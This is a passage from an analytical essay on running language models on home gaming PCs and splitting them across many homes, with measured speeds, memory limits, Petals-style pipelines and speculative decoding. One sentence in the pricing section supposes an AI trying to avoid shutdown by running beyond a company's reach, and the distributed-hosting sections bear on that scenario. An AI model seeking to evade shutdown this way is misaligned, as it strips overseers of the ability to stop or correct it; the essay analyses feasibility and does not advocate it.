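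This design partly solves a problem with Byrnes's 100 GB limit. Keeping most of an AI's knowledge off the graphics card works only if the computer can predict which parts it will need. A table indexed by the text makes that easy, because the last few tokens determine which entries to fetch. But the method suits only knowledge that can be filed under a short phrase, and the other 35 billion parameters still have to be in fast memory.

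### How fast one card writes

Real speeds are lower than the RTX 5090's theoretical limit of about 105 tokens a second with the four-bit Qwen 3.8 27B. In *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, Hessling ran the previous version of the model ten times on one RTX 5090 and averaged 52 tokens a second. The theoretical limit for that version was about 90 tokens a second, because it took up 20 GB of the card's memory.

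The older RTX 3090 can come closer to its limit. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) measured about 44 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model. The card reads 936 GB a second, which would allow at most 55 tokens a second with a 17 GB file.

Bartlett's card read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens a second, 35 times as fast as it wrote. All the tokens in a prompt are available at the start, so the card can fetch each parameter once and use it on many tokens. At two operations per parameter, the card did about 83 trillion operations a second while reading and only 2.4 trillion while writing, so most of its arithmetic capacity was idle when it wrote.

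Multi-token prediction uses some of that idle capacity. A small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as if it were reading them. It keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If the model keeps two guesses per pass on average, the card writes three tokens each time it fetches the parameters, so it can exceed the limit of 105 tokens a second.

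Qwen 3.8 27B has this feature built in, but it can be hard to get working. Tom's Hardware found that some programs didn't have enough memory to use it on some of the machines it tested. Hessling had hoped for 85 to 120 tokens a second with a similar method, but every attempt failed because of software problems. Better software can fix problems like these, so today's measurements probably understate what the same cards will be able to do a year from now.

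A mixture-of-experts model can also run faster because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. On an RTX 3090, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, writes nearly three times as fast as the 27-billion-parameter model. Memory bandwidth alone would allow several hundred tokens a second, so something else now limits the speed.

Even 52 tokens a second is fast by human standards. It is about 39 words a second, and people speak two or three. But reasoning models write a great deal before they answer. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. The model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of code, which took 21 minutes on Willison's hardware (a laptop and a small Nvidia desktop, both without a gaming card). With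 reasoning turned off, the job took 137 seconds and the drawing was worse. At Hessling's speed, an RTX 5090 would have needed about eight minutes for the better drawing.

That drawing was the best Willison had got from any model on a local machine. But when Willison asked for a picture of a circle, the model reasoned for several minutes about colours, textures and animation, and produced something far more elaborate than a circle.

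According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model also wrote at length in formal testing, producing 160 million tokens on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, against a median of 43 million for comparable models. An RTX 5090 writing 105 tokens a second, one after another, would take two and a half weeks to produce that many. The card could finish sooner by working on several questions at once, but that would not speed up a single long problem.

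A home PC therefore meets the human-speed condition for many tasks. A person would probably need more than 21 minutes to write the pelican code by hand. But the model can spend several minutes on other tasks that a person would do in seconds.

### What long inputs cost

An AI working on a large project needs a lot of text in its context. Each token adds to the delay before the model starts writing, because the model has to process the whole input first. Each token also takes up memory, because the model stores a set of intermediate numbers for it and uses them whenever it reads or writes another token.

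Some models now need a manageable amount of memory for long contexts. Qwen 3.8 27B accepts 262,144 tokens, about 197,000 words, and gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4-RTX5090* is a four-bit version built to use all of that context on one 32 GB card. If the parameters take up 17 GB, 15 GB is left for the context, which is at most 57 kilobytes per token. At the same rate, the 7 GB left over on a 24 GB RTX 4090 would hold about 120,000 tokens.

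Reading time is harder to avoid. Reading 120,000 tokens would take 78 seconds at the 1,540 tokens a second that Bartlett measured on a short prompt. It would actually take longer, because the model has to compare each token with more earlier ones as the text grows. A program can save the intermediate numbers and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text, so a person who asks ten questions about one document only has to wait for it to be read once. This saves less time for an AI agent, which works through a task by itself and keeps opening new files.

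Long contexts also slow down writing, because the card has to fetch the stored numbers along with the parameters. Tom's Hardware therefore advises against judging a machine by its speed with an empty context.

### A 748-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090

The most striking home-hardware result of late 2026 involves a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released it in September under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. According to the headline of Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026), it scored higher on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two leading closed models. Early outside tests suggested good value for money more than a clear lead in ability.

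On 3 December, Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) showed the complete model running on a machine with one active gaming card. The files total 510 GB and the card has 24 GB of memory, so most of the model was in the machine's ordinary memory. The model wrote 6,862 tokens at an average of 79 a second when asked for an animated drawing, and averaged 43 a second on 18 shorter requests.

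The model's structure makes this possible. It has 552 billion parameters in its main part and 196 billion in a lookup table like the one in Qwen4. The main part is a mixture of experts. It uses six of 384 experts for each token, plus one shared by all tokens, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Helix, a company that builds AI software, puts the number of active parameters at 16 billion when the model writes and 8 billion when it reads. At about four bits per parameter, each token the model writes therefore uses 8 GB of parameters instead of several hundred.

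The model can also draft five tokens at a time for the full model to check. Drafting works best on predictable text. The long answer was code for a drawing, which contains many similar lines, and that probably explains why it came out almost twice as fast as the short ones.

Axel Labs gave the model a log of 127,993 tokens and asked it for three values hidden near the beginning, middle and end. It found all three, but took 197 seconds to produce the first token of its reply. The machine read the log at about 650 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Bartlett's much smaller model on an older card.

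The machine had a server processor, the AMD EPYC 9534, and was not a home PC. The program used 468 GiB of ordinary memory, more than seven times the 64 GB in the gaming desktop that Tom's Hardware used for its tests. Three more GPUs were installed but idle. The processor can read from memory at about 460 GB a second through twelve channels. A desktop has two channels, which carry about 83 GB a second with memory like that in the Tom's Hardware machine. At that rate, a desktop would write about 8 to 14 tokens a second if the rest of the setup behaved the same way.

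An ordinary desktop also can't hold that much memory, since most motherboards take at most about 256 GB. A model compressed to two bits per parameter or fewer would fit. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, the model needs about 305 GB at four bits per parameter, 176 to 205 GB at two bits, and 128 to 145 GB at one bit, if the lookup table stays on a solid-state drive. But one of the one-bit versions has the same most likely next token as the original only 88% of the time, so it differs about once every eight or nine tokens. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as one synonym in place of another, but over a long task some will be mistakes.

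Reading the experts from a drive would reduce the memory needed but make the model very slow. A fast drive supplies about 7 GB a second, so a model that needs 8 GB per token would write less than one token a second unless many of the experts were already in memory. At that speed, Willison's pelican drawing would take more than seven hours.

Nobody outside Axel Labs can easily repeat its run. Local Model Watch notes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) that the company has not published its program's source code, or the machine's cost and power use. But other results make the speeds plausible. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* lists results for a compressed copy of the same model on an Apple computer with 256 GB of memory. The model wrote 28 to 114 tokens a second with contexts between 1,000 and 195,000 tokens. It read about 2,000 tokens a second, three times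 the reading speed of the Axel Labs machine.

A PC closer to the gaming computer in the home-PC claim can run a mid-sized model. The fastest result in RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* is 342 tokens a second for a compressed model with 180 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. The machine had an RTX 5090, a cheaper second gaming card, and 128 GB of ordinary memory.

| Model | Machine | Tokens written per second |
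|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | RTX 5090 | 52 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | RTX 3090 | 127 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, 180 billion parameters | RTX 5090, RTX 5060 Ti and 128 GB of memory | 342 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compressed | Apple M5 Ultra with 256 GB | 28–114 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, complete | RTX 4090 and a server with more than 468 GiB | 43–79 |

The extra memory adds less ability than one might expect. According to Alibaba's own figures, reported by 智东西, the new Qwen4-35B-A3B scores higher than the 180-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks, including tests of software engineering and office automation.

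Renting is also much cheaper than owning. DeepSeek charges 60 cents for a million output tokens at off-peak times, according to Franzen, and the Axel Labs machine would take three and a half hours to generate that many at its best speed. People will run such a model at home for privacy or to prevent a company from cutting them off, and an AI trying to avoid a shutdown would also want to prevent a company from cutting it off.

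### How far behind the frontier?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card matched the most capable models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. It compared them on four measures: two sets of exam questions, an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, and a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. By August 2025, GPT-5 had scored 69.

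Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use could be longer.

More recent estimates mostly cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that since January the best of these had been four months behind the best closed models on average. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one rating. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

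Those four months don't apply to home PCs, because open-weight models aren't always small. In August 2026 Alibaba released one with 2.4 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.2 TB, the combined memory of 38 RTX 5090s, so hardly anyone can run the model at home.

The ratings behind the four-month figure allow a rough update for one-card models. A Qwen 3.5 model from February 2026, with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, is rated 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is rated 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from February 2026, was nearly 12 points ahead of the Qwen model. The small model's rating is uncertain, with a range of about 141 to 151, so the lag could be some months shorter or longer. Still, ten months is near the top of Epoch AI's earlier range, so I would not take it as a sign that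 home models are catching up.

Developers' own scores suggest a shorter lag. Qwen 3.8 27B came out in August 2026, and 智东西's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, on one benchmark of repairs to real software and another of tasks on a computer desktop. That would be a lag of six months, but a commentator quoted in the report noted that most of the published scores came from Alibaba's own tests.

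Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models of all sizes were about four to six months behind in 2026 when the questions were public, and eight to ten months behind when they were private. Public questions can get into a model's training data, and developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Part of the difference may instead come from testing errors, because private benchmarks are often run on open models hosted by outside companies, some of which run the models slightly wrong. Even so, the difference is a reason to add some months to any lag measured on public tests, especially for small models. For the best one-card models of late 2026, a lag of about a year is a reasonable guess.

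A model's score also depends on the version of the test. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, first among 135 open-weight models of similar size, whose median was 9. The same model scores 20 on the current version. Its score of 52 looked close to the frontier partly because of what the older version tested.

### Work without supervision

Most benchmarks consist of separate tasks with clear answers, whereas a job involves long stretches of work in which early mistakes affect everything that follows. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes a small software business's use of models that run on one graphics card. The models were useful enough for the card to pay for itself in two or three months, though it was an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with much more memory than a gaming card. But Ellis could not trust the models to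 work unsupervised. They sometimes repeated the same steps endlessly or made things up, most often when they had been compressed to fit a consumer card.

Ellis wrote about Qwen 3.6 in June, and Alibaba has released two newer generations since. Willison found that Qwen 3.8 overthinks, which suggests that the model still has trouble judging when to stop.

Ellis also objects to the claim that local models are only about 12% behind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Qwen 3.6 27B solved 77.2% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%. The smaller model therefore failed on twice as many, 22.8% compared with 11.4%. The problems also come from well-known projects written in Python, while Ellis's company uses another programming language, Go, to write networked systems with many parts running at the same time.

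Doubling the failure rate does more damage on long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of such jobs, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes about 36%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, though a small model may also be worse at noticing them.

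Qwen4-35B-A3B is probably an improvement here. In Alibaba's figures, it beats Qwen 3.8 27B on ten benchmarks, including one in which the model operates a computer through typed commands. It also beats Inkling 2 Mini, a foreign model of about the same size, on 11 of 12 benchmarks, including tests of software engineering and professional work. These comparisons are between small models, so they don't show how close any of them is to a competent employee.

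Small models also store less knowledge. At the roughly 0.7 bits per four-bit parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, Qwen 3.8 27B can store about 2.4 GB of knowledge. That is half of what Zheng and Meister allow for a person, and a tiny fraction of what a model with trillions of parameters can hold. A PC with an internet connection can look up many of the missing facts, provided the model detects that they are missing instead of making up an answer.

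### Which standards does a home PC meet?

AI on a home PC already meets the lowest of the three standards for human-level AI, which is doing as well as an educated person on set tests. People who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant subject averaged 65% on GPQA, a PhD-level science exam. In Epoch AI's table, Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, with only 15 billion parameters, scored 69% on the exam's Diamond section in April 2025. By that July, a model with 32 billion parameters had reached 74%. The people answered a somewhat different selection of questions, so the comparison is approximate.

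The two-hour exam in the Metaculus question is harder. Internet access would help a small model with facts it lacks, but the interviewers could set problems that take many careful steps to solve. A model running on one graphics card might pass, though its benchmark scores are weak evidence that it would.

AI on a home PC can do many parts of a programmer's work, with the programmer checking the results and remaining responsible for them. This help is valuable, but no home PC yet does a professional's whole job. The DeepSeek run doesn't change that, because it needed a server, and because a benchmark score close to those of leading closed models doesn't show that a model can work reliably for weeks.

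The results from models that run on one graphics card come from exams, software repairs, office tasks and drawings of pelicans, so they are no evidence that such models can do original science at von Neumann's level. If home models stay about a year behind the best models, a gaming PC in late 2027, possibly with the same RTX 5090, will get roughly the test scores that the best models get now. Whether it could then do a professional's job depends on whether today's best models can, and on how much of their ability the tests fail to measure.

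## Can one AI be divided across many computers?

Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model needs the combined memory of 38 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Hardly any home has that many, but it isn't hard to find 38 homes with one each. Whether those cards could run the model together depends on how often they must exchange data and how long each exchange takes.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of several thousand numbers that represents the current token, does arithmetic on the list with its own parameters, and passes a new list of the same length to the next layer. The output of the last layer determines the next token. The model has to run the whole stack for every token it writes, and it normally can't start on one token until it has finished the one before.

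### Three ways to divide a model

The simplest method, pipeline parallelism, gives each machine several consecutive layers. The first machine runs its layers and sends the resulting list to the second, and so on until the last machine produces the token. Each machine sends one list per token.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines. They all work on the same layer at once, but each calculates only part of the result, so they have to combine their parts before continuing. They usually do this twice per layer, once after the step that compares the current token with earlier ones and once after the rest of the layer's arithmetic.

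A mixture-of-experts model can also be split by putting different experts on different machines. Each layer uses a few experts for each token. The token's list of numbers has to travel to the machines that hold those experts, and the results have to come back before the next layer can start, which again means two trips per layer.

Suppose ten home machines run a 60-layer model, and a message takes 40 milliseconds to get from any one of them to any other. For each token, the machines then spend this long waiting for messages:

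- divided by layers: 10 hops × 40 ms = 0.4 seconds
- divided within layers: 60 layers × 2 exchanges × 40 ms = 4.8 seconds

The tenth hop returns the finished token to the first machine, which needs it to start the next one. Dividing by experts also takes about 4.8 seconds, unless the chosen experts are on the machine that already has the list. Over the internet, dividing a mixture of experts by layers is faster, with each machine holding all the experts for its own layers.

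With tensor parallelism, the machines read their parameters at the same time, an advantage that these sums leave out. Suppose the model takes up 250 GB, uses all its parameters for every token, and is split evenly across ten machines, each with an RTX 5090 that reads its 25 GB share in 14 milliseconds. If the machines hold different layers, they work one after another, and the reading takes 140 milliseconds per token. Tensor parallelism cuts this to 14 milliseconds because each machine holds a slice of every layer and they all read at once. The next table adds the reading time to the waiting time.

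| Delay between machines | Time per token, divided by layers | Time per token, divided within layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ms (fast cable) | 0.14 s | 0.02 s |
| 5 ms (home Wi-Fi) | 0.19 s | 0.61 s |
| 40 ms (internet) | 0.54 s | 4.8 s |

The first delay is roughly what Geerling (2025) reported in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* for Apple desktop computers joined by cable. For devices on home Wi-Fi, *Prima.cpp* (2025) gives 3 to 7 milliseconds. In this example, the two methods are equally fast at a delay of about 1.1 milliseconds. Dividing each layer, known as tensor parallelism, can therefore speed up computers joined in one room, but people who join computers over the internet have to give each one whole layers. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also rule out tensor parallelism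 over the internet, though they use it among GPUs in the same machine.

This makes it much harder to build an AI out of very weak computers. A 60-layer model can be divided by layers into at most 60 pieces, so the 6,000 Raspberry Pis that match the arithmetic speed of IBM's Watson would have to share each layer among about 100 computers. If they were in homes 40 milliseconds apart, network delays would add at least 4.8 seconds to every token. Spreading an AI across a dozen gaming PCs is far more plausible than spreading it across thousands of Raspberry Pis.

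### Delay matters more than bandwidth

The machines send each other very little data. In a model the size of GPT-3, each machine passes the next a list of 12,288 numbers of two bytes each, or about 25 KB. A 100 Mbit/s connection sends that in 2 milliseconds, but the message then takes another 40 milliseconds to arrive. A connection ten times as fast would only cut each hop from 42 milliseconds to just over 40.

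Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, tested this by dividing the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 among three servers. The model generated 2.29 tokens a second at both 1 Gbit/s and 100 Mbit/s. When they raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100, the speed fell to 1.57 tokens a second. The longer delay added 0.2 seconds per token, which matches four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, from the user's computer to the first server, on to the second and third, and back to the user.

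Bandwidth matters more when the model reads a long prompt, because the lists for all the prompt's tokens have to cross every link. For 100,000 tokens, the lists total about 2.5 GB, which takes more than three minutes to send over one 100 Mbit/s link. The machines can pass the prompt along in portions and work at the same time, so ten links don't have to take ten times as long. But an AI agent that keeps opening new files would spend a lot of time on these transfers.

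Bandwidth also matters when many people share the machines. With only one conversation, at least nine of the ten machines are idle at any moment. Idle machines can work on other conversations, and each card can process several conversations every time it reads its parameters. A 100 Mbit/s connection can send about 500 lists a second, so the ten homes could write up to 500 tokens a second if they had enough memory for everyone's context. Each conversation would still get fewer than two tokens a second. An AI working as many separate copies could use all 500, but a single chain of reasoning would be limited to the speed of one conversation.

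### Petals

Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, the best-known system for running one large model on volunteers' computers, and first described it in *Petals* (2022). Each volunteer's machine, or server, holds several consecutive layers of the model. The user's computer holds only the parts that convert tokens to lists of numbers and back, which are less than 3% of the parameters in their main test model. The user's computer also measures the delay to each server and chooses the chain of servers that should take the least total time. The servers publish which layers they hold and how fast they are, and switch to other layers when this would increase the network's total output.

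The main test model was BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. In the most realistic test, 14 small servers ran it together. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs across Europe and North America. They used a mix of gaming and workstation graphics cards and had internet connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s.

| Model | Machines | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
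|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 3 servers with small data-centre GPUs | under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | the same | 100 ms | 1.57 |
| BLOOM (176B) | 3 servers with large data-centre GPUs | under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| BLOOM (176B) | the same | 100 ms | 1.23 |
| BLOOM (176B) | 14 servers on two continents | varied | 0.83 |
| BLOOM (176B) | 1 server with 3 large data-centre GPUs | none | 2.46 |

Spreading BLOOM across two continents therefore made it only about three times slower than running it on a single expensive server, and part of the slowdown came from the weaker cards. But 0.83 tokens a second is about 0.6 words a second, much slower than speech. Petals' website, *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*, lists top speeds of 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 and 4 for Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters. These speeds are fast enough for conversation but much less suitable for models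 that reason at length, since 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost half an hour at 6 tokens a second and more than three hours at 0.83.

Volunteers also switch off their computers. Each server stores intermediate numbers for the text so far, and these are lost if it shuts down, so the user's computer keeps a copy of every list that went into each group of layers. If a server drops out, the user's computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the saved lists. The new server can then rebuild the missing numbers without the other servers having to repeat their work.

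Borzunov and colleagues tested the method on a smaller BLOOM model split into four pieces, with simulated failures. Without failures, an ordinary program was faster, at 17.1 steps a second against 11.4 for Petals. But the ordinary program had to restart the whole text after each failure. When 1% of messages failed, it ran at only 0.18 steps a second on a 128-token text and could not finish a 1,024-token text within an hour. Petals slowed to 3.38 steps a second on the short text and 2.17 on the long one.

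Recovery takes longer when the context is long. After 100,000 tokens with a model the size of GPT-3, the user's computer would need over three minutes to send the saved lists at 100 Mbit/s. The method also requires another volunteer whose computer already holds the missing layers. A replacement that first had to download 25 GB of parameters would need more than half an hour.

In 2023, someone with a single gaming card had no better way to run BLOOM than to use strangers' graphics cards. Keeping the model in ordinary memory and copying its layers to the card for every token would have produced at most 0.18 tokens a second, even on ideal equipment. Axel Labs has since run one of the latest sparse models, four times the size of BLOOM, on a server with a single active gaming card. Anyone who can afford such a server has little reason to depend on strangers' cards for these models.

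### Successors to Petals

More recent systems mostly try to increase total output. Chen and colleagues extended Petals into a system called BloomBee. They first timed Petals as it handled 32 requests together, using a 30-billion-parameter model on three RTX 5090s. Network communication took 18% of the time in a data centre and 57% when the three cards were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Each transfer carried 416 KB, or 13 KB per request.

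BloomBee reduces the delay from sending data between machines. It moves some of the stored context to ordinary memory, so each card can hold more layers and the data makes fewer hops. It also compresses the lists without losing information, and works on one group of requests while another is in transit. On simulated 20 Mbit/s links, the low end of the 20–500 Mbit/s range that Chen and colleagues give for homes, it produced 67 tokens a second, 1.76 times as many as Petals. If all 32 requests shared that output equally, each got about two tokens a second. Chen and colleagues recommend the system for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

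*DeServe* (2025) has the same goal and reports 6.7 to 12.6 times the total output of an existing system on high-latency networks. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) extends the approach to PCs without a separate graphics card by dividing a model's layers among the graphics units built into Intel processors.

*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to shorten the wait for each request. It presents a program that divides each copy of the model among as few machines as possible and keeps those machines in one region, because an extra hop between machines usually adds more delay than an extra card saves. The program was tested on five machines with RTX 5090s and two with RTX 4090s, in separate data centres about 10 milliseconds apart. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it completed up to 3.6 times as many requests as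 an older system. When machines join or leave, it can work out a new plan for 256 GPUs in less than 10 milliseconds, although moving the parameters takes much longer.

Spreading a human-level AI across homes is also more plausible if it needs few machines. Byrnes's upper limit of 100 GB for a person's knowledge would fit on four RTX 5090s. If the AI worked like a language model and read all 100 GB for each token, four homes 40 milliseconds apart would need about 0.22 seconds per token, with 0.16 for the hops between homes and 0.06 for reading. That is about 3.5 words a second, slightly faster than people speak. Four people with gaming PCs might therefore be able to run an AI too large for any one of their machines, at least if it doesn't have to reason at length before it speaks. If the knowledge took up 400 GB instead, as it would in today's language models, the AI would need 13 cards and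 produce about one word a second.

Some newer software treats dividing a model as one of several options. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that pools many machines and either runs a model on the user's own computer, sends the request to another machine that can run it, or splits the model across several. When a single machine can hold the whole model, running it there avoids all the delays in these calculations.

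### Desktop machines in one room

Dividing a model works much better over a short cable. In late 2025 Geerling tested four Mac Studios, Apple's most powerful small desktops, which together had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000. Apple had just added remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer use another's memory without the usual network software. RDMA cut the delay from 300 microseconds to less than 50.

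Geerling compared two programs on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The one that divided the model by layers slowed down as he added Macs, while Exo, which used RDMA, sped up and reached 32 tokens a second on all four. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that with DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, Exo generated 21.1 tokens a second on one Mac, 27.8 on two and 32.5 on four. Four times the hardware gave only about 1.5 times the speed, so the main benefit is the extra memory. It allowed the cluster to run Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model too large for any one of the Macs, at 28.3 tokens a second.

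The short delay matters even at this distance. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) reported that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens a second over a standard connection between the Macs and 25 with RDMA. But Geerling, who was testing unfinished software, often had to restart the whole cluster.

Newer machines can run equally large models. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that four of the latest Mac Studios together generate more than 36 tokens a second with Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Each token requires reading about 25 GB of parameters. The four machines' combined memory bandwidth would allow about 190 such reads a second, so they reach only about a fifth of that limit.

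NVIDIA (2026) ran GLM 5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, on eight of its DGX Spark desktops, each with 128 GB of memory. The cluster generated 31 tokens a second for one user and 67 in total for eight users. An AI-generated summary on the same page gives results for the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, with each layer split across the machines. Eight machines ran it 3.05 times as fast as one, and software that shortened the exchanges between them raised the speedup to 4.43 times.

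With these clusters, a small company or a rich hobbyist can now run some of the largest open-weight models in an ordinary room, much faster than any group of scattered volunteers has. However, none of the clusters is a home PC in the sense of one gaming computer.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Machines spread across a network can reduce waiting by guessing upcoming tokens, as multi-token prediction does on a single card. Here, a separate, small draft model usually makes the guesses, and the large model checks them. *PipeSD* (2026) notes that this preserves output quality. The method saves trips across the network as well as repeated reading of the parameters. If each pass through the ten home machines yields three tokens on average instead of one, the wait per token falls from 0.4 to 0.13 seconds.

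The machines have to send a list for every guess, including the wrong ones, so drafting takes more bandwidth. Chen and colleagues worked out when it is worthwhile. Without the terms for calculation time, their condition is:

bandwidth > *B* × (*N* − *a*) × *D* / ((*a* − 1) × *t*)

*B* is the number of requests handled together, *N* the number of guesses sent for each, *a* the average number of tokens gained per pass, *D* the size of one list and *t* the delay per hop. Suppose the machines send eight guesses per request and gain three tokens per pass, with 25 KB lists and a 40-millisecond delay. A single user needs a connection of about 12 Mbit/s, which most home broadband can supply, but 32 requests handled together need almost 400 Mbit/s.

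BloomBee's results fit this pattern. Drafting was the best method in the data centre, but with 32 requests on simulated links of 500 Mbit/s or less, the system did better without it. Drafting therefore conflicts with high total output, but it suits a single AI thinking about one problem. Chen and colleagues also trained a small program to discard unlikely guesses after the first machine, which cut the data sent by 60% and kept 96% of the acceptance rate.

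Ordinary drafting still leaves most of the pipeline idle, since only one machine works on the guesses at a time. *SpecPipe* (2025) proposes filling the pipeline with guesses. As soon as the first machine finishes its share of the work on one token, it starts on a guess at the next, while the second machine works on the first token. *Speculative Pipeline Decoding* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and improves the guesses by giving the draft model intermediate results from several depths of the large model.

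If every guess were right, the ten home machines would finish a token every 40 milliseconds, or 25 a second, ignoring the time for calculation. After a wrong guess, they must discard the work that followed it and wait ten hops for the correct token's result. If four guesses in five are right, the average token takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 hops, or 0.11 seconds, so the machines would produce about nine tokens a second, compared with 2.5 without drafting.

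Real gains have been smaller. *FlowSpec* (2025), which also combines drafting with a pipeline, reports speeds 1.28 to 1.79 times those of the methods it was compared with. Drafting probably helps least at the points in a chain of reasoning where the large model takes a step the small one would not have produced.

### Would a different algorithm divide better?

All of these delays arise because today's language models pass each token through every layer in order. A human-level AI might use an algorithm that tolerates delay better. The brain appears to use one, because its long-distance signals are slow. A spike travelling at 5 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres, roughly the distance between the two halves of the brain, and the thinnest fibres are slower still. A message between two homes in the same region can also arrive in 20 milliseconds.

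The amount of data passing between the two halves is also not obviously too much for the internet. The following estimate is only an illustration. About 200 million fibres connect the halves. At the average rates used in estimates of the brain's computation, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, they carry 20 to 200 million spikes a second. With an efficient code, recording which fibre fired, and when to the nearest millisecond, takes about 15 bits per spike at the low rate and 11 at the high rate. The total is 0.3 to 2.3 Gbit/s, about half in each direction. Two computers simulating half a brain each would therefore each have to upload 0.15 to 1.1 Gbit/s. The lower figure is within the range Chen and colleagues give for homes, and the higher one is about twice the top of that range.

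Cutting the brain into more pieces need not increase the traffic per machine much. If a thousand computers shared the 20 billion neurons of the cortex, each would simulate 20 million. If every neuron's spikes had to reach ten other computers, each computer would send 20 to 200 million spikes a second, as many as all the fibres between the brain's two halves carry.

The comparison fails in several places. Nearby neurons exchange signals within a millisecond or two, and a cut between them would raise that delay to 40 milliseconds. The gap between the hemispheres is the easiest place to cut, because the brain is already adapted to a delay there. The fibres between the hemispheres may also fire more often than the average neuron, which would increase the traffic. Internet delays vary, while delays in a nerve fibre are fairly constant, so an algorithm that depended on precise timing would have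 to wait for the slowest message.

There is some evidence that the two halves of the brain can work with much less communication. Surgeons have cut most of the fibres between them in some people with severe epilepsy, who can still hold a conversation and live fairly normal lives. But the halves had usually developed together for years before surgery, and one half usually produces most of the speech, so this doesn't show that an AI could learn or do science in two poorly connected parts.

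Nobody yet knows how to write the brain's algorithm as a program, even if it would divide well across machines. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, as Byrnes assumes, machines 40 milliseconds apart can exchange messages about seven times during it. An AI could think at human speed across many homes if it needed no more than seven exchanges per thought and each of its parts could do a lot of work between exchanges. On the ten home machines, today's language models would complete less than one token in 0.3 seconds, unless they guessed ahead.

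## Do many copies add up to more than one mind?

If each home runs its own complete AI instead of sharing one large model, the machines only need to send each other text. A token of text takes about four bytes, whereas machines sharing a model the size of GPT-3 have to send each other 25 KB per token.

The team Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* needed very little network capacity. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one program for two weeks and wrote 140 million tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 560 MB, or about 460 bytes a second for the whole team, less than a tenth of what a 1990s dial-up modem could carry.

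Each machine has to hold a complete copy, so a group of home PCs can run no better AI than the best one that fits on a single PC. The group has to make up for any weakness in that AI by running many copies of it.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an artificial mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrated this last kind by comparing people with other animals, whose minds are not just slower versions of ours.

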